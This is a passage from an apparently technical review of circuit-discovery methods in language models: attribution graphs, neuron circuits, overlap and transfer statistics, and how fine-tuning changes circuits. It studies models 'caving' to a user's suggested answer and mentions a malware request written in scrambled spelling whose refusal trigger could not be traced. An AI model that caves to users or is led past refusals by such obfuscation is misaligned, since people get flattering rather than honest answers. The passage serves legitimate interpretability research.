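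The pruned graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. For the addition prompt, the graph showed one group of paths that computed the last digit and others that computed the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed correct, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 produced 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The results support separate paths for the last digit and the size, but not every detail of how the last-digit path works.

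Over many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. The predictions were much less accurate many layers after an intervention. The interventions in the case studies kept attention patterns fixed, so they excluded any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

### Public tools and a joint assessment

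Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, that May. The models listed in May 2026 on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page were:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | – |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | – | Yes |

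Llama 3.1 8B is not on the list. The package on that page comes from a copy of the project's code, so it may lag behind the main version. Neuronpedia reports that circuit-tracer now supports transcoders from Meta researchers, which keep a fixed number of features active, so it is worth looking for newer sets before using the tool on Llama 3.1 8B.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a joint assessment of attribution graphs. They report that several groups had built the method independently and reproduced many of the original findings on small models. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B first activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than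 per-layer ones with a similar number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic.

Lindsey and colleagues' main reservation is that a graph shows only how a model handled one prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry-like operations. Transcoder graphs break this structure into many separate features, each covering certain combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes often block the paths a researcher wants to follow.

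### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Researchers use these methods on the assumption that the model's own neurons are poor units for a circuit. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on the Llama 3.1 8B base model with subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and after "The parent", the reverse. In three harder versions, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or the verb belongs to a clause inside the sentence. For each version, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentence openings and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. Their metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms.

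They built circuits of increasing size from the highest-ranked units, set the other units of the same kind to their average values, and measured faithfulness and completeness. The attention heads therefore kept running in the neuron experiments, so the neuron counts below don't include everything the task needs.

Earlier comparisons had measured neurons at the output of the feed-forward block. Arora and colleagues' first finding was that using the activations before the block's final projection made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same performance. They suggest that this is because the block applies its non-linear function to each activation separately, which encourages distinct roles for individual activations. The projection then mixes the activations together.

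When neurons were ranked with integrated gradients, their circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Ranking the neurons with RelP closed the gap. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, with each neuron counted once for every position where the circuit uses it. The model has 458,752 neurons at each position. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with integrated gradients, circuits of feed-forward activations were also much smaller than circuits of feed-forward outputs, and close in size to circuits of SAE features.

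### How RelP estimates an effect

RelP runs the ordinary forward pass, but treats three quantities as constants when it computes gradients: the attention weights, the rescaling factors, and the factor σ(z) in SiLU(z) = z σ(z). A neuron's score is

score(v) = (v − v′) · ∂M/∂v

where v and v′ are its activations on the original and altered prompts, M is the metric, and the derivative comes from the model with those constants.

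RelP can capture an effect that an ordinary gradient misses. At z = −1.28, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28, where its slope is zero. Multiplying z by the slope therefore gives an estimated effect of 0, although changing z to 0 would raise the output by 0.28. RelP replaces the slope with σ(−1.28) = 0.218, and −1.28 × 0.218 gives the correct −0.28.

The block also multiplies two values that both depend on its input. If the values are 4 and 3, their product is 12, but multiplying each value by its gradient gives 4 × 3 = 12 and 3 × 4 = 12, a total of 24. RelP uses a half rule, which halves these gradients so that the scores are 6 and 6 and add up to the product. Without this rule, the score would double each time a path went through a feed-forward block.

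RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. RelP's approximation affects only the ranking of neurons, since they tested the chosen neurons in the unmodified model. RelP also works without an altered prompt if v′ is set to zero, which helps when matching pairs of prompts are hard to write. Even with v′ set to zero, circuits built from neurons were considerably smaller than those built from the alternatives.

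Circuits needed about 100,000 connections (edges) among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. These edges are a small part of the model but far too many for a person to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They picked out 23 of these by hand, using descriptions that another language model had written for each neuron, and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

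To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggested. For example, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name another state's capital. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. In the "say a capital" group, changing one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, on most of the 50 questions.

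The test on all 50 questions is stronger evidence than the six groups, because Arora and colleagues chose the groups by reading the labels and picked a separate multiplier for each. The result agrees with the Gemma 2 2B graph, in which features for the state also came between the city and the capital. It doesn't rule out a direct route from Dallas to Austin in Llama.

### Weighing the units against each other

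Ameisen and colleagues viewed neurons less favourably, finding that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed them on measures of readability and of how much of the computation a graph captured. But they selected neurons by setting every activation below a threshold to zero, which can keep strongly active neurons that don't affect the answer. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect, but compared them quantitatively with SAE features, not transcoders. Neither study shows how well-chosen neurons compare with cross-layer transcoders on the same prompts.

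Neurons are more faithful units because they are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error terms. When they gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not identify what triggered the refusal.

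A small circuit of neurons may still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose scores almost perfectly separated sums ending in 1 from other sums, but its automatically generated description mentions the word "and" before lists. With learned features, a large dictionary can split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They had to group features by hand to get a readable graph.

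Using neurons also avoids the compute needed to train a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, which is slightly larger than Llama 3.1 8B, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100. At that rate, training separate CLTs for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the three Tülu 3 checkpoints would take roughly 15,000 hours, and the features of the four CLTs would not necessarily match.

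Using one dictionary for all four checkpoints avoids training one for each, and one of circuit-tracer's demonstrations applies transcoders from the Gemma 2 2B base model to its assistant version. But fine-tuning may create something the dictionary has no feature for, in which case the change shows up only as a larger error. A neuron keeps its place in every checkpoint, so a researcher can directly measure whether its activation or effect has changed. Its role may change, so its old label also needs checking. Neurons are therefore the better starting point for comparing descendants of Llama 3.1 8B. Transcoders are more useful for a readable account of a single model that already has trained transcoders.

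### What fixed attention leaves unexplained

Attribution graphs and RelP both hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. For multiple-choice questions, that can be the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further work found three features that respond to the correct option, and interventions indicated that they play a crucial part, but how they direct attention remained partly a guess.

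One way to fill the gap is to split the attention score itself. If d_s and d_t are the directions of features at the query and key positions, and a_s and a_t are their activations, the score is approximately

sᵢⱼ ≈ Σ_s Σ_t a_s a_t (Q d_s) · (K d_t) / √128

leaving out error terms and the rotation for position. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the head's attention. With 100 features on each side there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions, and several heads may share the work. The OpenMOSS graphs on Neuronpedia list the pairs that matter most for each of their simpler attention units. Patching one head's query or key in the original model, as Dang and colleagues did for pronouns, needs no substitute at all, but the researcher must already know which head to test.

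## When two circuits count as the same

A researcher might find a caving circuit in the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 and another in the RLVR checkpoint, with different lists of edges. Training may have changed the mechanism, or the search may have selected different edges of the same mechanism. To tell which, the researcher needs a criterion for when two circuits count as the same and an estimate of how much the list of edges varies when the search is repeated on one checkpoint.

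### Three standards of sameness

The simplest standard is shared components. If E_A and E_B are the edge sets of two circuits, their overlap is the intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index:

overlap(A, B) = |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no common edge score 0. Scores in between can be lower than expected. Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges score 50/150 = 0.33, and a 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit scores only 0.5.

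Another standard is transfer, which asks whether one circuit can do the other's job. With f(A, b) for the faithfulness of circuit A on the prompts of task B, and f(B, b) for that of task B's own circuit,

transfer(A→B) = f(A, b) / f(B, b)

Only the list of edges moves from one task to the other, since all the activations come from task B's prompts. To compare two checkpoints, the researcher applies the list from one checkpoint to the other. Transfer can succeed in one direction and fail in the other.

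The third standard is function. Two circuits meet it if they carry out the same steps, even with different components. Circuits in separately pretrained models can meet only this standard, because head numbers don't correspond between the models. It is the hardest standard to test, because the researcher has to say what each part computes. The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching used to check whether the answer changes as it should if the proposed steps are right.

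These standards can disagree. Suppose either of two heads in layer 13, P or Q, is enough to carry the user's letter to the last position, where head R in layer 17 uses it to raise the logit of B. One search returns the edges embedding→P, P→R and R→output, while another returns embedding→Q, Q→R and R→output. The circuits share one of five distinct edges, an overlap of 0.2, yet each transfers perfectly and both carry out the same steps.

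Two circuits could contain the same head and still differ in what they compute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a head in the "John and Mary" circuit keeps its general role but carries different internal signals on different prompt templates.

### Overlap expected by chance

Even random circuits share some edges. If a model has N edges and each circuit is a random selection of a proportion p, they share p²N edges on average, and their union contains (2p − p²)N. The expected overlap is approximately

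p²N / ((2p − p²)N) = p / (2 − p)

For two circuits that each have 2.5% of the edges, the overlap expected by chance is 0.025/1.975, or about 1.3%. In Llama 3.1 8B's graph of 1,592,881 edges, each circuit would have about 39,800 edges, and the two would share about 1,000 by chance. The expected overlap rises to 2.6% for circuits with 5% of the edges and to 17.6% for circuits with 30%. An overlap of 20% is far above chance for circuits with 2.5% of the edges but close to chance for circuits with 30%.

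Overlap above this baseline is still weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the baseline gives every edge the same chance of being chosen, while some edges matter in circuits for different tasks. The edge from the embedding to the first feed-forward block, for example, mattered in both the verb-agreement and the animacy circuits described earlier. The overlap between each circuit and circuits for unrelated tasks is a more demanding baseline.

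### How much repeated searches differ

An edge's score is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts the researcher used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP's estimates in place of exact effects, it often exceeded the mean. When a cutoff decides which edges belong to the circuit, small shifts in score can produce a different circuit, because edges near the cutoff can move from one side to the other.

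To see how far this affects the final circuit, they ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original dataset and the same size as it. They used GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its assistant version on three standard tasks. Pairs of circuits from bootstrap samples had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

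Surprisingly, resampling the prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing the prompts did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts and fills the remaining places with repeats. The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

The search settings also affected which edges were selected. On the "John and Mary" task in the Llama assistant model, combining scores across prompts by their median gave a circuit of 6 edges, and combining them by their sum gave one of 7. The reported overlap of 0.182 means they shared only two edges. But all the circuits in this comparison had only 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers its overlap with the original to 6/8 = 0.75.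 These results are a good reason to measure stability, but they are weak evidence about how stable a large, faithful circuit in Llama 3.1 8B would be.

Bayat Makou and colleagues worked with more faithful circuits. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the correct answer was "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, based on how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training data. A control condition sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The rule for finding the answer was the same in all five conditions. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with three independent draws of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits. In this table, the chance overlap comes from the formula above, and the last two columns give the circuits' accuracy on the condition in which ACDC found them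 and on the other four.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
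| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The share of edges in the circuits fell from 29–32% in the smallest model, depending on the band, to 2.5–3.2% in the largest. Pythia-1B breaks the trend because it has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, and therefore a much smaller graph. The average circuit had about 410 edges in Pythia-70M and about 2,260 in Pythia-1.4B, so the falling percentages don't mean that larger models need fewer connections for the task.

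Circuits were also less repeatable in larger models. Some of the fall in overlap is due to the lower chance baseline, but most of it remains after correcting for chance. On a scale where chance is 0 and identical circuits score 1, the same-band overlap is 0.75 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest.

The comparison between the two overlap columns matters most for anyone tracking change. It shows that a low overlap between the circuits for rare and common words is weak evidence that the model copies them by different mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, running ACDC once on rare words and once on common ones gives an overlap of about 0.37, but running it twice on words from the same band gives only 0.385. The difference between bands is statistically reliable in all five models, but it is tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches.

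### Different edges, same computation

The circuits worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own, losing 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. Circuits from separate draws of the same band were just as interchangeable, although only 21% to 27% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three draws. In the four larger models, keeping only the edges that ACDC found in at least three of the five conditions preserved nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

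Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples from a set of equally good circuits. When two routes are interchangeable, ACDC keeps only one, and a small difference in the prompts can determine which one it keeps.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the same tests can detect a real difference. The check used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on feed-forward blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

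The evidence that the Pythia circuits are interchangeable has a weak point. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their explanation is consistent with a single mechanism, but it also means a circuit found on common words can leave out edges needed for rare words.

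Their interchange interventions add less evidence than the high scores suggest. They replaced the residual vector at the last position with one from another prompt, and in the four larger models the answer followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But they report this result for the layer where the replacement worked best, which was the final layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The vector may already contain the answer at that layer, so replacing it is weak evidence of how the model found the answer. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found different edges with broad transfer. Neither task tests whether the result holds for more complex behaviour such as caving.

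More data would reduce the noise in a search, but it might not lead to a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of this network reproduced its outputs perfectly, and a single part could be read as a sequence of logic gates in several valid ways. Two different algorithms also got perfect scores on the interchange test, so even judging by function did not single out one explanation.

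The Pythia results suggest that this problem extends beyond toy networks, but they don't settle its cause. Bayat Makou and colleagues find direct support for two explanations, noise in the search and the existence of several equally good minimal circuits. To show that the model itself contains independent routes, they would have to ablate several of the circuits in a targeted way. Méloux and colleagues also caution that their bootstrap results are consistent with non-uniqueness but could come from limited data or poor estimates.

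*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic response that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets a researcher control it. This view works less well for tracking change. In the example with heads P and Q, suppose fine-tuning disables P but the model still caves. A researcher who had found the circuit through P would report that the caving mechanism was gone, while one who had found the circuit through Q would report no change.

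### One task, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also hide differences between prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran EAP-IG on variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The variants of each task differed only in wording, complexity or subject matter. For the "John and Mary" task, they changed active sentences to passive ones, added a third person, or replaced the names with letters. Every circuit had 5% of the model's edges.

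For each pair of variants, they measured how much less faithful one variant's circuit was than the other variant's own circuit. They counted a failure when this shortfall exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts.

| | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26 | 37 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 | 43 | 3 |
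| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In one task, the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Edge overlap was a poor guide to whether pairs of circuits transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way, so overlap alone could not distinguish the first two groups.

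The seven complete failures are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Where transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or two different mechanisms may partly overlap. Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but did not repeat the search on new discovery prompts, so some of the smaller failures may come from noise in which edges EAP-IG chose.

A circuit can be highly faithful and still combine several mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of the edges in this mixed-task circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A study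 of caving that mixed several kinds of cue could likewise find one faithful circuit that combines separate mechanisms.

To separate such mixtures, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their individual edge scores before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, this mostly separated the two variants. In four of those seven, the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method is useful for suggesting where a dataset might be mixed, but its groups need testing.

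### Transfer needs a baseline too

A circuit may score well on another task without sharing its mechanism, because some tasks give almost any circuit a fairly high score. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) has enough data to see this. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano used EAP-IG and 500 prompt pairs per task to find circuits for ten tasks in five models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the faithfulness of five of the Qwen3-8B circuits, each with 2.5% of the edges. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task they tested it on.

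| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | First step of a sum | Sentence structure | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| First step of a sum | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Sentence structure | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

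The circuits for arithmetic written in digits ("2 * 12 + 3") and in words ("two times twelve plus three") are nearly interchangeable. Neither circuit helps much with sentence structure or verb agreement. The "first step" task asks which part of an expression to calculate first, and the sentence-structure task asks a similar question about grammar. Kisako and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out any shared structure, but the circuits don't transfer well between them.

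Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate, but the evidence is stronger in one direction than in the other. In Qwen3-8B, arithmetic circuits have almost no effect on verb agreement, but the verb-agreement circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.24 on sums in digits, which is 40% of the 0.60 reached by that task's own circuit. At 0.60, the task's own circuit also leaves out a good deal of how the model adds. When they instead used the smallest circuit that passed 85% faithfulness on each task, the separation in Qwen3-8B became clearer.

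The need for a baseline is most obvious in Llama 3.1 8B. On the "first step" task, the verb-agreement circuit scores 0.40 and the task's own circuit 0.51, so transfer is 78%. Eight of the nine circuits found on other tasks score between 0.40 and 0.45 on this task, including those for choosing "he" or "she" and for naming categories. A score of about 0.4 is therefore close to what an unrelated circuit gets, so the 78% transfer is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

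### Comparing two checkpoints

Before comparing circuits from two models, a researcher should report how much repeated discoveries differ on one model. For the DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Tülu 3, this could work as follows:

1. Find the circuit several times on each checkpoint, using new prompts each time but the same template, settings and number of edges.
2. Report the overlap between circuits from the same checkpoint next to the overlap between circuits from different checkpoints.
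3. Test every circuit on both checkpoints, and include circuits for an unrelated task as a baseline.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples and, tentatively, an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Repeated searches on the four larger Pythia models found circuits that were almost interchangeable in use, even though their overlaps were well below 0.8. The spread across searches is therefore more informative than a fixed threshold.

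Bootstrapping takes little compute with EAP-IG if the researcher saves the edge scores for each prompt, because each new sample only requires averaging the saved scores again. For 500 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, this requires storing about 800 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. With ACDC, the researcher has to rerun the whole search for each new sample. The 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten hours each, on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

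The transfer test should keep only the edges in the circuit. Many studies keep every output of each selected component, which lets information pass through connections that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping every output raised the accuracy of the circuit formed by the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, which made a very incomplete circuit look almost faithful.

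Suppose circuits from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint have overlaps between 0.45 and 0.55. An overlap of 0.48 between checkpoints would then be no evidence of change. An overlap of 0.25 would show that the search now tends to select different edges, but the old circuits might still work. There would be good evidence that training changed how the model produces the behaviour if the DPO circuits transfer well to one another on the DPO checkpoint but consistently lose faithfulness on the RLVR checkpoint, where the RLVR circuits remain faithful.

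## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Once there is good evidence that fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) changed how a model produces a behaviour, the next step is to identify the kind of change. Fine-tuning could strengthen an existing circuit, change its connections, add a mechanism that turns it on or off, or build a new circuit.

### Four hypotheses and what they predict

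Suppose a head in layer 13 brings in the letter the user suggested, B, and a head in layer 17 uses it to raise the logit of B. Suppose further training then makes the model go along with the user's suggestion more often. If training strengthened the circuit, both heads do the same thing as before with a larger effect. If training rewired it, the layer-17 head now takes its input from another source, such as a head whose output depends on how confident the user sounds. If training added a switch, the two heads work as before, but a few neurons now activate them whenever the prompt is in chat format. If training built a new circuit, heads or neurons that previously had no effect on the answers to these prompts now carry the suggestion.

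| Training has | Components that matter | Connections between them | Test that would support this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened a circuit | Same as before, with larger effects | Same as before | Scaling up the same components in the old model produces the new behaviour |
| Rewired it | Same as before | Different, by more than repeated searches differ | Undoing the training only in the weights that form the new connections restores the old behaviour |
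| Added a switch | Same as before, plus a small part that controls them | Same inside the circuit | Changing only the controlling part turns the whole circuit on or off |
| Built a new circuit | Some that had no effect before | New | Undoing the training in those components removes the behaviour, and scaling up the old circuit does not produce it |

Listing the important heads isn't enough to tell strengthening from a switch, because the heads are the same in both cases. Several of the hypotheses can be true of the same training run, and which ones seem to hold can depend on the unit of analysis. For example, a feed-forward block that contributes more after training looks strengthened as a block, even if the extra contribution comes from neurons that were inactive before.

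### Early findings

The strengthening hypothesis is associated with Prakash and colleagues' 2024 study of entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts such as which object is in which box. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found fine-tuning enhanced the existing circuit without replacing it.

Also in 2024, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks. They concluded that fine-tuning forms thin "wrappers" on top of abilities from pretraining, which remain underneath. According to the summary in *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), a wrapper usually occupies a small part of the network, and further fine-tuning easily removes it.

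Lee and colleagues came to a related conclusion that year, finding that DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing existing capabilities, which remained recoverable (cited in Gupta and Gupta, 2026, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*). Counting toxic outputs alone would not reveal this. Llama 3.1 8B may be a more recent example of a switch, since Gupta and colleagues found that about 200 generic assistant examples activate cue-following heads that the base model already has.

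Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked circuits across checkpoints during fine-tuning on mathematical tasks. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that this study found mainly reorganised edges, with less change in which components took part. This supports the view that fine-tuning rewires circuits, but part of the pattern could come from how circuits are compared. Changing a circuit's heads also changes its edges, but the edges can change while the heads stay the same, so noise in the search will tend to appear in the edges first.

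Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found that reasoning models had attention-head circuits that were absent from the base model, according to *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026).

### Evidence that the important heads stay the same

Two studies from September 2026 examined what a model does when its prompt contradicts what it learned in training, for instance by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Pandere and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of three models. They ranked every attention head by how strongly a small change in its output would shift the model between the prompt's answer and the one learned in training.

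The paper set a decision rule before the comparison. An overlap above 0.6 between the sets of top heads would mean that training had "gated" the circuit, so that the same heads have new strengths. An overlap below 0.3 would mean that training had "rewired" it, so that largely new heads matter. These terms differ from the ones in the table above. The last column of the results below follows from the edge overlaps reported in the paper.

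| | False claim followed, base model | False claim followed, assistant | Overlap of top heads | Edges shared by the two top-50 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 0.74 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 0.60 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 0.82 | 35 |

The assistants were much less likely to accept a false claim stated in one short sentence. When a longer passage presented the same claim with supporting detail, all six models followed it at least 87% of the time. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer made the base models follow the prompt far less often, while ablating random late-layer heads had little effect.

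Pandere and colleagues conclude that training reweighted the same circuit in all three families. The evidence is good for the heads in Llama and Gemma. Qwen's overlap of 0.60 is at the threshold, and 22 of its 50 strongest edges after training were not among the 50 strongest before. They reasonably call Qwen's wiring ambiguous, but they don't report how much the results vary when the search is repeated on one model, so the 22 new edges could reflect rewiring or noise.

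Gupta and Gupta compared nine ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Five used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers to each prompt against one another. Three used SFT and one used DPO. They tested the models on 1,089 facts that the starting model knew, using prompts that contradicted those facts. Each model's score was the share of its answers that followed the prompt, counting only answers that clearly followed either the prompt or memory. The starting model scored 0.558. The GRPO versions scored between 0.563 and 0.595, SFT on mostly contradictory examples reached 0.620, and DPO reached 0.646. On test questions similar to the DPO training data, DPO raised the score from 0.586 to 0.964.

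To find the heads responsible, they removed each of the model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight with the largest effects. They repeated the search in six of the trained models. The SFT and DPO models each shared seven of the eight heads with the starting model, and the two GRPO models they searched shared all eight. Two random sets of eight would share 0.19 heads on average. None of the eight was among the top heads for recalling facts without a contradicting prompt. Removing the eight heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on contradictory prompts but by only 0.35 on the recall task.

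They also took the starting model's average activations when it followed the prompt and subtracted its average activations when it followed memory. Adding the resulting direction to the starting model, at a strength that passed their checks for side effects, reproduced 35% of the improvement from DPO. This is direct evidence that part of the improvement was available before training.

The reverse experiment is less convincing. When Gupta and Gupta subtracted the direction from the model trained on contradictory examples, its rate of following the prompt fell to 0.267, compared with 0.672 when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Training had raised the main score by only 0.062, so the subtraction removed far more than training could have added. Gupta and Gupta also acknowledge that the subtraction left more answers that clearly followed neither the prompt nor memory. The direction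 affects the behaviour, but this doesn't establish that training worked by increasing it. The starting checkpoint was already an assistant, so the study also can't show whether the checkpoint's original post-training built the eight heads.

### Measuring how much attention changes

A simple way to look for the effects of training is to compare attention patterns before and after. Li and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For head h in layer l, they compute

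ΔAₗₕ = (1/n) Σₖ (1/dₖ) Σᵢ KL( Aᵢ,before ‖ Aᵢ,after )

KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here n is the number of test prompts, dₖ is the number of tokens in prompt k, and Aᵢ is the head's attention pattern at position i. Averaging over the heads in a layer gives one value for that layer. The divergence is 0 if a head's weights stay the same. If its weights on three tokens change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the divergence with natural logarithms is 0.5 × log 2.5 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = 0.27.

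They fine-tuned all the parameters of four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama-2-7B. Llama 3.1 8B was not among them. Each model learned three kinds of task, with two datasets for each:

| Task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | Yelp, SST-2 |
| Answering questions about a passage | SQuAD, CoQA |
| Translating English into French | KDE4, Tatoeba |

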